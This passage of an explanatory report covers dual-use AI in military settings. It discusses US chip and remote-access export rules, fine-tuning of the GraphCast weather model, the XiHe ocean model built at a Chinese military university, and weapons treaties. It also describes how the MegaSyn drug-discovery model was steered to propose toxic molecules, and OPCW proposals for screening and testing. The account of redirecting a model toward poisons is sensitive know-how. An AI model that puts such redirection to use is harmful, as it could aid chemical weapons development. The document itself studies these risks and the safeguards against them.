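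In May 2016 the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), also in Mianyang and directed by a major general, unveiled a supercomputer that could do at least a thousand trillion calculations a second. The Washington Post reported in April 2021 that CARDC used the machine to simulate the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, and that the machine ran on Phytium chips. Before the Commerce Department listed Phytium, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the chips, told the paper that it was not aware of any of its products going to a military user. Phytium had signed an agreement with another Taiwanese supplier stating that its chips were not for military use.

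The evidence for this account varies in quality. CARDC scientists reported in papers from 2018 and 2019 that they had done their calculations on Phytium chips, but the papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. Company records link Phytium's founding to the Tianjin supercomputing centre, which NUDT runs. Former American officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous, said in the article reprinted by the University of Colorado Boulder that this particular computer simulates missiles. Given Ye's paper and CARDC's work, their claim is very probably true, but nobody has published a record of the jobs the machine ran.

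CARDC had been on the Entity List since 1999, but it still got chips from Phytium, which was not listed until 2021 and could legally use American design software and a Taiwanese factory. American software remained hard to control after that. The South China Morning Post later reported that a published study involving an NUDT professor had used an American company's program to simulate the aerodynamics of a hypersonic missile.

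### Chips and remote access in December 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has controlled advanced AI chips by their performance as well as by their buyer. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which addresses the gap that Phytium used. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

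Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send chips like it to China.

For years a Chinese company could get around export controls by renting the same chips in a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million in total processing performance (roughly 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or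 "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. It exempts qualifying American-owned customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and that it is meant to stop people from using remote computing to get around the limits on chip shipments.

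A cloud company can see who its customer is and how much computing the customer rents, so the rule relies on those two facts. It avoids the question of which job is running, which caused so much trouble with the Cray. But above the threshold, it treats a Chinese cancer institute and a Chinese missile designer alike. Below the threshold, exporters still need a licence for chips they know are for nuclear weapons or missiles, but they may be unable to find out what the chips are for.

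Much scientific AI also uses too little computing power to reach the threshold. Google DeepMind trained the weather model GraphCast on 32 of its own chips, with a combined TPP of about 141,000, or little more than 1% of the limit. The rule targets companies training large general models, and a military weather service could train a forecasting network while staying far below the limit.

India's position has changed a great deal since 1987. Pradhan (2025), writing for an Indian defence institute, noted that an American scheme for approved buyers let Indian participants use goods for some military purposes as well as civilian ones, while Chinese participants could use them only for specified civilian purposes.

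### Model weights and the exemptions for open science

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control AI models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally removed the category. The United States therefore has no export category specifically for model weights.

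The former control would have had little effect on specialised scientific models. GraphCast was trained on 32 chips for about four weeks, and even at full speed they could not have performed more than about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, nearly 5,000 times below the threshold. The control also expressly excluded published weights.

This exclusion follows from a general exemption in the US Export Administration Regulations. The regulations generally do not cover unclassified technology and software that the owner has published without restrictions on further distribution, such as a paper in a library or a file on a public website. With a few exceptions, such as some encryption software, nobody needs a licence to send published material abroad, even to an organisation on the Entity List. NUDT can therefore download the published weights of an American weather model without a licence, although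 it needs one to buy an American chip.

A related exemption covers fundamental research, which the regulations define as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies to technology and software that arise from the research and that the researchers intend to publish, so a university can discuss unfinished work with foreign colleagues. The exemption ends if the researchers accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. It doesn't cover equipment, so a foreign laboratory needs a licence to import a controlled computer even if it promises to publish its results.

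The policy behind this goes back to a directive that Reagan signed in 1985, two years before he approved the Cray sale. It told the government to classify research that was dangerous enough to need protection and leave the rest unrestricted. The case for this approach is that science depends on open exchange, and that a licence is useless for a file anyone can copy. The case against it is that the government would have to recognise the danger before publication, because copies can't be recalled afterwards, and a model's military uses may not be obvious that early.

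Models described as open are not always published in the legal sense. Google DeepMind provides the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only to approved academic applicants, who may not pass them on. Weights released on such terms probably do not qualify for the exemption, but they would still rarely need a licence now that 4E091 is gone, unless they were going to an embargoed country or a listed organisation, or were intended for a prohibited use such as missile design.

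The exemption for published weights does not cover everything people do with them. Separate rules restrict how Americans can support foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes, even when the export regulations do not apply to the items involved. An American engineer may need a licence to help a foreign missile laboratory fine-tune a model that the laboratory could download without one.

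## AI weather and ocean models in military forecasting

A military weather centre could probably adapt an AI weather model without a foreign engineer's help. *Efficient Fine-Tuning of 37-Level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis* (Subich, 2025) describes how a scientist at Canada's civilian weather service retrained Google DeepMind's GraphCast on the service's own data. The training took a little over nine days on four graphics chips, and the retrained model forecast the lower atmosphere more accurately than the service's main physical model.

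### How GraphCast makes a forecast

GraphCast covers the globe with a grid of points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. At each of the roughly one million points, it tracks five quantities near the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six others, such as wind and humidity, at 37 levels of the atmosphere. One snapshot of the atmosphere therefore contains about 235 million numbers.

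The network takes two snapshots, one of the present and one from six hours earlier, and predicts how the numbers will change over the next six hours:

$$\hat{x}_{t+6} = x_t + f_\theta(x_t,\, x_{t-6})$$

$x_t$ is the snapshot at hour $t$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The program then feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input, and forty rounds produce a ten-day forecast.

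The first part of GraphCast's network gathers the grid's values onto a coarser mesh of triangles, with corners about one degree apart. In each of the next 16 stages, every corner combines its values with those of the corners it connects to. Some connections span much of an ocean, so distant conditions can affect the result within a few stages. The last part converts the result back to the fine grid. GraphCast has only about 37 million weights, too few to store even one snapshot exactly, so it has to learn patterns that hold on many different days instead of memorising past weather.

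Google DeepMind trained this version on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, beginning with single six-hour steps. Because errors in one step carry into the next, the developers then trained the network to forecast two steps in a row, then three, and so on up to 12 steps, or three days, adjusting the weights to reduce the average error over the whole sequence. Users can run the trained model to make forecasts without repeating this training.

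Lichtenhan's *SECAF PhD Fellowship program leads to groundbreaking research in AI weather forecasting* quotes Captain P. Trent Vonich, a US Air Force officer who studies AI weather models, on how much less computing power they need. He says a home computer running one can now produce a ten-day global forecast in about 20 minutes, while the leading physical models need an hour on one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

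GraphCast replaces only the forecasting step, so a weather centre still has to supply the opening snapshots, which forecasters call analyses. The centre produces an analysis in much the same way as a reanalysis, but for today's weather.

### Fine-tuning GraphCast in Canada and the United States

Each weather centre's analysis differs systematically from ERA5. In Canada's case, the largest difference was in the humidity of the stratosphere, the dry layer above most of the weather. GraphCast takes each value as a scaled distance from its long-term average, $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ is the usual spread. When Subich gave it Canadian data scaled with ERA5's averages and spreads, large errors built up in the stratosphere.

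Subich therefore recalculated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from Canadian data and let the network adjust to them. The next stage changed the weight given to errors at each height, and later stages lengthened the forecasts. The training data covered July 2019 to December 2021, with four snapshots a day.

| Forecast length in training | Examples | Hours on four chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours, new averages and spreads | 10,240 | 3.2 |
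| 6 hours, new weighting of heights | 81,920 | 31.0 |
| 12 hours | 20,480 | 24.8 |
| 1 day | 10,240 | 22.3 |
| 2 days | 10,240 | 61.3 |
| 3 days | 10,240 | 81.7 |

The total is about 224 hours, or 37 chip-days. This is about 4% of the 896 chip-days that Google DeepMind used for the original training, although that training ran on a different kind of chip.

Subich tested the result on weather from 2023, which was not used to train the network. The next table shows the typical error, converted to metres, in the 500-millibar height, the quantity the ENIAC team predicted in 1950.

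| Forecast length | Canada's physical model | GraphCast before fine-tuning | GraphCast after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.9 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| 5 days | 37.1 | 38.7 | 31.7 |
| 10 days | 87.6 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

Before fine-tuning, GraphCast was worse than the physical model at forecasting one and five days ahead. After fine-tuning, its error was 12% lower than the physical model's at one day, 15% lower at five days and 9% lower at ten days.

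NOAA took the same approach. Subich reports that an early NOAA version used about 18 months of the agency's analyses. NOAA found that the operational version, AIGFS, predicted large-scale weather patterns and hurricane tracks significantly better than the agency's physical model. NOAA still runs the physical model, and a spokesperson told CBS News that the agency did not intend the AI models to replace it.

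A military weather centre that wanted its own version would need about what Subich had: two or three years of its own analyses, one computer with four suitable chips, and someone who understands the training. The final run used about 900 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,800 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Salaries and failed attempts would cost much more, but still very little compared with a supercomputer.

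Writing the training software may have been the hardest part. Google DeepMind released the code that runs GraphCast but not the code that trains it, and a straightforward replacement needed more memory than the Canadian chips had. Subich found a way to fit the training into the available memory and published the code and the new weights, so any other civilian or military centre can now skip that work.

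### What the models still do badly

GraphCast does not predict cloud cover or visibility, both of which matter to pilots. A forecaster can estimate cloud from the predicted humidity, or train another network to do so. GraphCast's predictions are also six hours apart, and fog can form and clear within that time.

Learned models also tend to blur small features because of how they are trained. If a network predicts a sharp, intense storm 100 kilometres from the real one, the usual error measure penalises it twice, once for the storm that did not happen and once for missing the one that did. A faint, spread-out storm gets a smaller penalty, so the network learns to blur whatever it cannot predict accurately. In Subich's five-day temperature forecasts, patterns about 80 kilometres long had only a quarter of their real variance.

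Underestimating wind speed can be dangerous in forecasts of tropical cyclones. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of 70 storms in 2025 from AIFS, the learned model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its estimates of peak wind were wrong by 28.9 knots on average, and nearly always too low. The team then trained a small correction to the predicted wind, which reduced the error to 10.8 knots, statistically indistinguishable from the 10.2 knots of a specialised Google DeepMind model. One scientist directed the work, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed and built the correction in a few hours.

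The correction did less well on storms that strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, reducing the error from 71.1 knots to 20.9. The official human forecasts had a similar error of 20.1 knots. Both predicted winds nearly 20 knots too low on average.

Early versions of NOAA's model also understated the strength of Atlantic storms, though they predicted the storms' tracks better than the physical model. For AIGFS, NOAA changed the error measure so that it no longer favoured blurred forecasts, and it reports that intensity forecasts are now about as good as the physical model's. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 past storms, which predicts intensity well from data with points 28 kilometres apart. Researchers had thought this required a much finer grid, and they do not yet fully understand why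 the model works without one.

Local detail remains difficult to forecast. A square 28 kilometres across contains 784 one-kilometre squares, and many different wind patterns within it would fit the same coarse forecast. A network can learn which patterns are likely, but only from detailed examples, which ERA5 lacks. WeatherNext 3, which Google released in August 2026, partly addresses this by training directly on weather station readings and taking in live satellite images. It makes hourly forecasts for points spaced as little as 5 kilometres apart.

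### What armed forces have bought and studied

Most public evidence of military interest in AI weather models concerns contracts and research. It is harder to tell which models military forecasters consult day to day, partly because they can look at a civilian agency's public AI forecasts.

In July 2024 the US Navy began a six-month contract with WindBorne, a start-up that makes weather balloons and a learned weather model called WeatherMesh. Reim reported the deal in the trade press in *AI Weather Forecaster WindBorne Wins U.S. Navy, Air Force Contracts*, but the fullest description is in Ocean News' *WindBorne Partners with US Navy to Accelerate Its AI Weather Forecasting Models*, which reads like a company announcement. The contract paid WindBorne to extend WeatherMesh to forecasts several weeks ahead and improve its predictions of tropical cyclones. It also paid for tests of how much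 computing an expanded version would need to meet the Navy's operational requirements. These tests show that the Navy was seriously considering operational use, but not that it went ahead.

NOAA has been a WindBorne customer since early 2023, and the company already had contracts with the Air Force and Navy before the 2024 awards, so this is not a case of the Navy taking over a product that began as purely civilian. WindBorne claims that its WeatherMesh model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and advertises this as a way of "bringing the command center to the field".

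The military's larger purchases have been of data. In October 2026, Udinmwen's *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye* reported an Air Force deal worth up to $49 million for WindBorne's balloon data. The balloons stay up for more than a month and steer by changing altitude to catch winds blowing the right way. In April, PlanetiQ (2026) announced a four-year, $15 million Air Force contract for satellites that study the atmosphere by its effect on navigation satellite signals. Space War's *PlanetiQ Wins 15 Million Dollar Air Force STRATFI Deal* lists training AI models among the Air Force's intended uses.

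Spending more on observations than on models makes sense because anyone can download good weights, but a forecast still depends on accurate data about the starting conditions. Vonich's work with Greg Hakim at the University of Washington suggests how much this matters. They took an AI forecast of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and adjusted its starting conditions hundreds of times to bring the forecast closer to what had happened, which removed 90% of the error.

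This method works only in hindsight, because the program needs data on how the heatwave turned out before it can correct the starting point. Lichtenhan's article, which the Air Force published, nonetheless presents it as allowing a nearly perfect ten-day forecast. Some of the adjustments may also have compensated for flaws in the AI model rather than errors in the observations. Still, the result suggests that better measurements could improve forecasts considerably.

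The Navy has also asked small companies for AI forecasts that civilian models do not yet offer. *High-Resolution Environmental Forecasting*, a survey by RallyPoint One, a contractor working on a feasibility study, describes the request, numbered N252-105. The forecasts would cover the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and ionosphere for any place in the world, in squares less than a kilometre wide and layers about 10 metres deep. They would help small units, amphibious landings and drone crews. The contractor recommends fine-tuning a large pretrained model, such as GraphCast, for Navy and Marine Corps tasks. That would be a clear case of repurposing, but so far it is only a proposal.

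The U.S. Air Force and Navy are also making it easier to use rented computers. *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future* (Albon, 2025) reports that the Air Force's weather organisation expected to finish moving to cloud computing in 2026. The Navy has rewritten the code of NAVGEM, its physical model of the global atmosphere, partly so that it can run on commercial cloud services.

### XiHe and the French ocean archive

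Civilian data went directly to military scientists for XiHe, a Chinese machine-learning model of the ocean (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *XiHe*, 2024). At least 11 of the paper's 19 authors, including the first, worked at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university on the US Entity List. Most of the others were at civilian universities, and one was at a government centre for marine forecasting.

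The team trained XiHe mainly on GLORYS12, an ocean reanalysis. Mercator Ocean International, a forecasting organisation in France, produced GLORYS12 for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. It gives the daily state of the ocean since 1993, at points a twelfth of a degree apart, or about 9 kilometres at the equator. The team added surface winds from ERA5 and sea surface temperatures from Britain's Met Office.

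A Chinese military university built the ocean model XiHe using an archive from Mercator, a French forecasting organisation. XiHe predicts sea surface height, as well as temperature, salinity and currents at 23 depths down to 644 metres. It produces a ten-day forecast in 0.35 seconds on one chip. On a standard international test for 2019 and 2020, it was more accurate than the operational systems of France, Canada, Australia and Britain. Its 60-day forecasts of currents were better than Mercator's 10-day forecasts.

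Some of the neural network's lead over the physical model may come from blurring its forecasts, which tends to lower average error. Small, fast-moving eddies are hard to place correctly weeks ahead, and a physical model that predicts a sharp eddy in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the real eddy and once for predicting one where there is none.

Navies care about ocean temperature and salinity because both affect the speed of sound in water, and therefore how far away sonar can detect a submarine. Eddies also affect this, according to RallyPoint One's survey. A navy predicting sonar conditions would need much of what XiHe produces, and the model's developers work for the armed forces. But their affiliations do not prove that the Chinese navy uses XiHe, and Wang and colleagues mention only "marine activities" as the purpose of ocean forecasting.

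### Licences and data-sharing rules

Google DeepMind originally released GraphCast's weights under a Creative Commons licence that prohibited commercial use, as the copy at Hugging Face's *DeepMind GraphCast* still shows. The licence did not ban military use, because it defines commercial use as use intended mainly for commercial advantage or payment, and an air force that makes forecasts for its own crews is not selling anything. A contractor that sold it those forecasts would probably have breached the licence. Anyone who shared modified weights had to do so on the same terms, but the licence did not require sharing, so a military centre could have kept its version on a classified network.

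Google has since dropped the commercial restriction. Its open-source page lists WeatherNext 2, the cyclone models and two older models, including WeatherNext Graph, which appears to be GraphCast under a new name. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone use the weights for any purpose, including sale, if they credit the source, so a defence contractor can now build a product on them. The page does not list WeatherNext 3, the newest and most detailed model.

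Google has more control over live forecasts. Its *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) allow any internal use but exclude residents of certain countries. These include Iran and North Korea but not China. Japan, South Korea and Indonesia are also on the list, possibly because of local rules about who may issue forecasts. The terms do not mention armed forces, but they require users to follow Google's separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Google can ask users to identify themselves and can cut off their access.

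Under Google's newer terms, a forecast becomes free to reuse one hour after the time it refers to, when it is still useful for research but no longer for planning. Google's policy on military work may affect which customers the company serves, but it does not bind anyone who has already downloaded the model weights.

The European training data is just as open. The Copernicus licences for ERA5 and GLORYS12 require attribution but do not exclude armed forces, so NUDT appears to have broken no rules by using either archive.

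The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, encourages this openness. Its 2021 data policy commits members to exchange "core" data, including the basic observations needed for global forecasts, free of charge and without conditions on use. A member that restricted core data to civilian use would be breaking the policy. Members may attach conditions to other data, which the policy calls "recommended". The WMO cannot enforce the policy, as European governments showed in 2022 when they cut off Russia's satellite feed. The policy also doesn't cover the weights of trained networks. When members adopted it, such networks did not yet match the best physical models.

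### Whether a forecast counts as a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has its own policy of reviewing weapons for legality.

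An ordinary forecast almost certainly falls outside this rule, as it does outside ENMOD. It does not injure anyone or damage anything, and the same forecast can be used by a bomber crew, a supply convoy and a rescue team. That changes if an armed force builds the network into a weapon. If a missile used predicted winds to time the release of its warheads, a proper review would have to consider how often those predictions are wrong. Software that uses forecasts to recommend targets or times of attack is a harder case, because lawyers disagree about whether tools that only advise a commander count as a means or method of warfare.

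Even if a review did cover forecasts, it would probably block few uses, because it assesses whether the law prohibits a use, and forecasting the wind is rarely illegal. The rules on conducting attacks matter more, since they require commanders to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. A good forecast can help with this, for example by showing which way smoke from a burning fuel depot will drift.

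### The case for open forecasting and the case for limits

Google DeepMind estimates that tropical cyclones killed more than 700,000 people over the past 50 years. The company found that its model's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people an extra day to prepare. In 2025 the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen quickly and strike Jamaica. The model was one input to the warning, since the National Weather Service describes such models as guidance that forecasters use alongside their other tools. Publishing the model's weights lets poorer countries make similar forecasts without buying a supercomputer.

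Forecasting also depends on exchanging data, because no country can observe all the weather that will reach it. Armed forces contribute to this exchange as well as benefit from it. Civilian planners use a national forecasting system that combines the Navy's NAVGEM with NOAA and Air Force models. Allen and colleagues trained and tested their correction on American wind records for typhoons in the western Pacific, which come from a warning centre that the Navy and Air Force run together. If civilian agencies refused to share with armed forces, they could lose data they need.

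The argument for limits is that forecasts help attackers as readily as rescuers, and that learned models make small armed forces more independent. A force that reads forecasts on a foreign website may reveal which places it is interested in, and the website's owner can block its access when a war starts. If the force runs the model on its own computer, it avoids revealing its interests this way and is less vulnerable to being cut off.

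It does not completely avoid the second problem, because it still needs a fresh analysis every day, usually from one of the large centres. Restricting access to that analysis is the most practical way to impose a limit, but it would also make civilian warnings worse in the country concerned. The limit may not last, because NOAA researchers have made a first attempt at AI forecasts that do not depend on the usual analysis, and WeatherNext 3 already takes in satellite observations directly.

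Restricting the weights of global weather models now would achieve little, since copies are widely available and China has several good models of its own. Keeping them open also has very large benefits. The argument for openness is weaker for detailed data on the ocean below the surface. Fisheries, shipping and climate research use such data, but fewer lives depend on having it promptly, and it is more useful to a navy hunting submarines. Delaying the release of the newest and most detailed ocean data would do little harm to science. A delay would not have stopped the development of XiHe, which was trained on records that were already years old, but it could make such a model harder to run in wartime for a navy without good observations of its own.

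## A drug-discovery model that designed toxic molecules

An air force may lawfully use almost any weather model. Military use of drug-discovery models is more restricted, because nearly every government has promised never to develop chemical weapons, with or without AI. In 2021 a small American company showed how easily someone could use such a model to design poisons.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to speak at Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference that meets every two years to discuss how new science could affect chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted to know how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the company's team as admitting that "the thought had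 never previously struck us".

The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and predicts how they would behave in the body. It normally steers away from molecules likely to be toxic. For the conference, chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina steered it towards them instead. In under six hours, MegaSyn produced about 40,000 candidates. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, these included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of them predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina found it unsettling that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

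Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list of molecules or test any of them. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible. In March 2022, Ekins and Urbina published a short commentary with two arms control specialists, Cédric Invernizzi and Filippa Lentzos. They also briefed the White House science office. No armed force took part, so this was a demonstration of dual use rather than military repurposing.

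### How far a prediction is from a weapon

Nobody made any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a model and how many candidates it will then produce, but not that those candidates are toxic. There is reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, because picking the highest scores among thousands of candidates also tends to pick the model's largest errors. The known chemical weapons on the list show that some of the predictions were right, but they are much weaker evidence that the unfamiliar molecules are toxic.

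Even if a molecule is as toxic as predicted, using it as a weapon requires making it in quantity, keeping it from breaking down, and delivering it to a target. In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the cancer researcher Chris Bassil points out that drug developers face many of the same obstacles, which partly explain why AI had not yet produced miracle cures. He expected these obstacles to delay AI-designed poisons too, at least in the near term.

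Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, made a similar objection based on past programmes. She told Scientific American that they have repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought it could be premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it could readily lead to a weapon.

The computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay made the most detailed criticism in *A different shade of grey* (2022). He agreed that the redirection was easy, and said that practically everyone in the field already knew this. But he argued that the models of the time could not reliably judge whether a molecule could be made at a reasonable cost, and that weapons designers care about many properties besides toxicity. He also argued that existing chemical weapons are lethal enough that hardly anyone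 has a reason to invent new ones. He worried that frightening headlines would lead to rules that hindered harmless research without stopping a capable state.

The company's team had conceded part of this in the commentary. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that they thought a user would still need expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but that such software "dramatically" lowers the technical threshold. They also thought the step from design to physical molecule might not be large, because many companies make molecules to order and governments regulate them poorly. Ekins and Urbina told Scientific American that the work was a first step in drawing attention to misuse, and that they did not want to portray useful tools as bad.

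This is a fair answer to the charge of alarmism, but it does not give Ben Ouagrham-Gormley the evidence she wanted. Getting that evidence would have required making the poisons, which is a good reason to go without it. The critics were right that turning a list of molecules into a weapon takes much more work, and that most of the remaining technical work is not the kind MegaSyn does.

Part of von Csefalvay's argument is now dated. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a report by expert advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the chemical weapons treaty. It finds that AI tools are speeding up the search for workable ways to make a molecule, and that automated laboratories are reducing the need for hands-on skill. Most of these laboratories are still in advanced research settings. The argument that existing weapons are deadly enough does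 not depend on what the software can do, and it still looks strong.

Some biologists have similar doubts about AI and disease. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* often said that nature is already better than anyone at making pathogens more dangerous. They also struggled to explain why someone would need AI to misuse biology. Some of their scepticism came from AI tools giving them wrong or incomplete answers, but they expected the tools to improve.

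### A ban that depends on purpose

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. Article II defines these weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".

Under what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, the treaty bans chemicals by their intended purpose rather than by a fixed list. A newly invented poison is banned as soon as somebody makes it as a weapon, even if no official has heard of it. Governments and inspectors use the treaty's lists, known as schedules, to determine which chemicals to declare and check. Export controls, by contrast, mostly depend on lists, which is why the United States has had to keep revising its lists of chips and buyers.

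People can easily lie about their intentions, so the definition includes a more objective test, which is that the types and quantities of a chemical must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. A laboratory that says it is testing gas masks can justify a small sample of nerve agent, but not a warehouse full of it. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, an explanation by India's national authority for the treaty, describes this test as protection against abuse of the intent test.

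The treaty's permitted purposes include medicine, industry, farming, research and protection against chemical weapons. An army can therefore legally repurpose a civilian drug-discovery model to look for antidotes or improve its detectors. The treaty also allows military uses of chemicals that do not rely on their toxicity, such as burning poisonous rocket fuel.

A substance can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention undertakes not to use riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare", according to the English text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry.

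The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies the same principle to germs and toxins. Its members may not develop, produce or keep them in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban applies whatever the agent's origin, so it covers germs designed with AI as well as natural ones. Governments may still study dangerous germs to develop vaccines and treatments. To outsiders, this research can look much like the early stages of a weapons programme, because both may need the same germs and some of the same experiments.

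The chemical and biological weapons treaties are much stricter than ENMOD, the 1977 convention on environmental warfare. They forbid weapons even if the damage would be neither widespread nor lasting, and a state can break them without attacking anyone.

### Inspectors for one treaty and none for the other

The two treaties differ greatly in how anyone can check whether members comply. Under the chemical treaty, governments declare their relevant chemicals and factories, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations on site. About 90 states submit declarations, ranging from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. A member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. No government did so in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and the accused might retaliate.

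The biological treaty has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange information each year about matters such as their high-security laboratories, but many do not. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

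Biological weapons are harder to monitor than chemical weapons. A factory that makes chemical weapons in bulk needs large amounts of ingredients, but germs multiply, so quantities are much less informative when a small sample can become a large stock fairly quickly. But without any inspections, other governments have to rely mainly on intelligence agencies and defectors, whose claims are hard to check in public.

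As of early 2024, the biological treaty did not have a standing scientific advisory body either. That February, IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to test how one might work. They used AI as the test topic and called for continuous review of its implications for biology.

### Whether a computer design can break the law

A file of molecular designs does not fit the chemical treaty's definition of a weapon, which covers chemicals, munitions and equipment. But the treaty's members also promise not to develop chemical weapons or make military preparations to use them. Development starts before production, so a government that designed poisons on a computer as part of a weapons programme would probably be in breach before its chemists made anything. The biological treaty also bans development, so the same reasoning applies to designs for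 germs and toxins.

Neither treaty defines exactly where research ends and development begins. A government accused of breaking the ban could say it was studying possible threats, and the designs alone would not disprove this. An investigator would need other evidence of purpose, such as orders, budgets, or work on munitions.

On this reading, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals broke neither treaty, since it ran the software to warn people about misuse and made none of the molecules. The treaties also bind governments rather than companies. The chemical treaty applies to private people and companies indirectly, because each member country must make the forbidden activities a crime under its own law.

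The OPCW's advisers have since proposed something similar to the company's exercise. They recommended that OPCW staff explore AI tools for mapping chemicals related to known weapons and anticipating new ways of making them, to prepare for future threats. The results could be as dangerous as the company's, and the OPCW would have to guard them accordingly. Its protective purpose would be the main legal difference between this work and the start of a weapons programme.

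### How the OPCW has taken up AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012 and discussed AI in part of a section of a 2018 report. In October 2024, the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with 190 participants. A working group of 15 members from 14 countries then studied the subject during 2025 and published a report with 16 recommendations in March 2026.

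Several of them deal with the OPCW's paperwork. Nearly a third of the states that submit declarations use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to enter the data by hand. The group recommended an AI system that would translate and organise declarations while experts check its output. Software could then look for inconsistencies that a person might miss in thousands of pages. This would help inspectors whether or not a cheating government had used AI.

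To deal with misuse, the group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies whose AI tools help chemists plan how to make molecules. It would pay special attention to tools that the public can use without any check on who they are. The report identifies some possible safeguards for these companies:

- They could verify users' identities before giving them access to advanced features.
- They could screen requests and block attempts to design prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals.
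- They could test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

The OPCW report takes the testing idea from a biology paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which recommends targeted tests for models that could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The OPCW group also wants a list of warning signs that national authorities could use to recognise misuse. Authorities have traditionally watched purchases of chemicals and equipment, but the group expects purchases to give only a partial picture as more chemistry moves to automated laboratories that customers use remotely.

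None of these proposals obliges a company to do anything. Hotchkiss and Mousannif presented the findings in April (*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They said the group had considered only the science, and that political questions were for the OPCW's Director-General and the member states. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon does not need rewriting, because the general-purpose criterion already covers any chemical weapon designed with AI. Checks on software, however, would need either national laws or the companies' cooperation.

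### Withheld data, controlled access and American rules

Some developers of biological models leave hazardous data out of the training set. For example, the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA across whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. This protection is partial at best, especially once a model's weights are public. Leaving out this data also makes a model less useful to people developing vaccines against dangerous viruses.

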